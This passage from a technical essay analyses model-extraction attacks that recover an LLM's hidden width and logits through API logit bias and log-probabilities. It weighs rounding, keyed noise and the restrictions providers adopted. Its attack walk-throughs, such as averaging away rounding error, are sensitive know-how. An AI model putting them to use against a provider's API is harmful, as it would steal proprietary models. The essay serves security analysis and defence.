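A provider can also limit the precision of the bias. One version of OpenAI's current reference lists biases as whole numbers. If the API enforces this, a single comparison gives a logit gap only to within one, although comparing many tokens with one another would narrow it further. Coarse biases offer little protection if the API still returns exact log-probabilities, since the third method in the table works even when the attacker can only choose between a bias of 0 and −1.

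### What rounding would do to the attack

Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Finlayson and colleagues proposed rounding as a defence or tested it. Its effect would depend on the attacker's method.

Rounding would almost completely stop the method that uses a bias of −1. Lowering the logit of a token with probability p by 1 raises the top token's log-probability by about 0.63p. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the increase is about 0.0006, which is too small to show at two decimals.

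Rounding affects the reference-token method much less. The method subtracts one rounded log-probability from another, so rounding to two decimals puts each recovered logit off by at most 0.01. An attacker could reduce this error by changing the bias on a third token, which shifts both log-probabilities by the same small amount. Over many such shifts, the average of the rounded differences approaches the true difference, as with stochastic rounding.

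An attacker who only wants the width may not need this extra step. Rounding errors can hide the width only if they produce singular values as large as the smallest real ones. If the errors behave like independent random noise, each has a standard deviation of δ/√12. For n replies with l values each, the largest singular value of the errors is then roughly

(δ/√12)(√n + √l).

This is an estimate, because rounding errors aren't truly random. Under Weyl's inequality, which holds for any errors, no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the error matrix. A gap must therefore remain if that largest value is less than half the smallest nonzero singular value of the unrounded matrix.

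The closest available test is by Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*. They collected the logits of Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, for 10,000 short prompts. In one series of tests, they added a fixed amount to a random half of the logits in each reply. The standard deviation of this noise is half the amount added, which makes it possible to work out a rounding step with the same typical error:

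| Change to the logits | Rounding step with the same typical error | Estimated largest singular value of the errors | Drop at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to two decimals | 0.01 | 0.8 | not tested |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.1 | 8 | not tested |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.17 | 14 | clear |
| Noise of 0.5 | 0.87 | 70 | only a bend in the curve |
| Noise of 1.0 | 1.7 | 139 | gone |
| Noise of 2.0 | 3.5 | 279 | gone |

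By this estimate, rounding to two decimals would disturb the singular values about 17 times less than the noise of 0.1, which left the width plainly visible. Rounding to one decimal would probably not hide the width either. Rounding to whole numbers might hide it, since the largest singular value of the rounding errors would be about 80.

The table assumes that the API rounds the logits themselves. With the reference-token method, each recovered logit contains two rounding errors, one of which is shared by a group of four logits. This could make the largest singular value of the errors up to about 2.4 times larger. With rounding to one decimal, it would be at most 19, well below the level at which the drop began to fade.

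Sending more prompts also helps the attacker. Increasing the number of prompts from 10,000 to 40,000 should at least double the real singular values, while the estimate for the errors grows by only 36%.

Tests on models that use low-precision arithmetic also suggest that coarse outputs do not stop the attack. Four of the open models that Carlini and colleagues measured ran in float16, where neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.016 apart. If those models also computed their logits in float16, their larger logits were coarser than two decimal places, yet the attack found each model's width to within one. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 also made no noticeable difference.

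Boyle and colleagues found that the ranking of Mistral-7B's tokens was enough to reveal the model's width, without any of the original logits. They replaced each reply's logits with random numbers, sorted so that the most likely token got the largest number, the second most likely the next largest, and so on. The singular values still showed a signal at the true width. This experiment used the full ranking of all 32,000 tokens, which no ordinary API returns, but it suggests that rounding has to be coarse enough to scramble the order of many tokens before it hides the width.

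### Noise that an attacker can't average away

Since small errors don't hide the model's width, Boyle and colleagues tried larger ones. Independent noise in every reply would be a poor choice because it averages out over repeated queries, as it does with simple models. Adding the same noise to every reply also fails, because it raises the measured width by at most one. Multiplying all the logits in a reply by a random factor damages the model's answers and still leaves the width visible.

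Their defence instead computes the noise from the model's hidden vector and a secret key. Repeating a prompt therefore produces the same noise, which an attacker cannot average away, and different prompts get unrelated noise. The strongest version first applies the softplus function to the logits, which widens the gaps between the most likely tokens and makes it harder for noise to change their order. It then adds normally distributed noise to a quarter of the logits.

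This version withstood every attack the researchers tried. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, fell from 57.8% to 56.6%, and its text was about as fluent as before. Adding the same amount of noise without softplus lowered accuracy to 55.3%.

The defence mostly preserves the text, but it is less attractive to customers who use the probabilities. On average, it moved about half of the total probability from some tokens to others, so a log-probability from this service would be almost meaningless as a measure of confidence. Rounding log-probabilities to two decimals is a weaker defence, but it changes each probability by at most 0.5%.

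Providers could also change the model's design. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding meaningless dimensions to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Finlayson and colleagues suggest designs without a narrow hidden vector before the output, but this requires training a new model and might not remove all the low-dimensional structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that many modern models have approximate low-dimensional structure even in their logits over whole sequences of tokens. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts.

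### What providers changed

According to their blog post, Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. In OpenAI's API, logit bias stopped affecting the returned log-probabilities.

This works better than rounding. An attacker can no longer use a bias to bring hidden tokens into the list, so each reply shows only the logits of the model's top-ranked tokens. If each reply gives 20 values and they always belong to the same tokens, the replies span at most 20 dimensions, but an attacker needs values for thousands of tokens to find a width of 4,096. The slower search without log-probabilities may still work where an API accepts biases. Chen and Gong's 2026 attack, which recovered logits from the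 chosen token alone, also relied on adding biases.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore call removing log-probabilities "theoretically insufficient". They expected removing logit bias to be effective because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack. But removing logit bias takes away a useful way for customers to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would keep some of that control.

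### Log-probabilities in late 2026

OpenAI has since gone further with its newest models, though not necessarily for security reasons. Its *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities, but gives no reason. The changelog also has no entry for the March 2024 restriction.

Support for log-probabilities varies across OpenAI's other models. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may not accept every setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, but that some requests for more than one alternative token caused server errors. They ran these tests in early 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour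 since. In August 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models on Microsoft's cloud listed both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported.

Support for log-probabilities varies more across other providers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 60 providers. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, many open models and all the available xAI models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. In the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface didn't yet support them. The thread doesn't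 cover Google's own interface or its current models.

OpenAI's description of the log-probability setting doesn't include the number of digits returned. A user in another forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, called the values "quantized" but gave no measurements. So there is no good evidence that any of these providers rounds log-probabilities to protect its models.

Even a short list of values can reveal things other than weights. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the 20 highest logits to predict attributes of the input that the user hadn't asked about, and did better than chance with as few as 100 examples. This is a privacy problem rather than model extraction, and restricting logit bias wouldn't solve it.

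When a provider removes log-probabilities, honest customers also lose a way to check whether it has quietly changed its model. Chauvin and colleagues sent an API the single letter "x", recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply, and compared the averages over ten requests with earlier ones. In tests on open models, this could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on text alone.

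The check needs averages because the values vary between identical requests. If they vary by more than the rounding step, averaging would also let both customers and attackers recover some of the digits that rounding removes.
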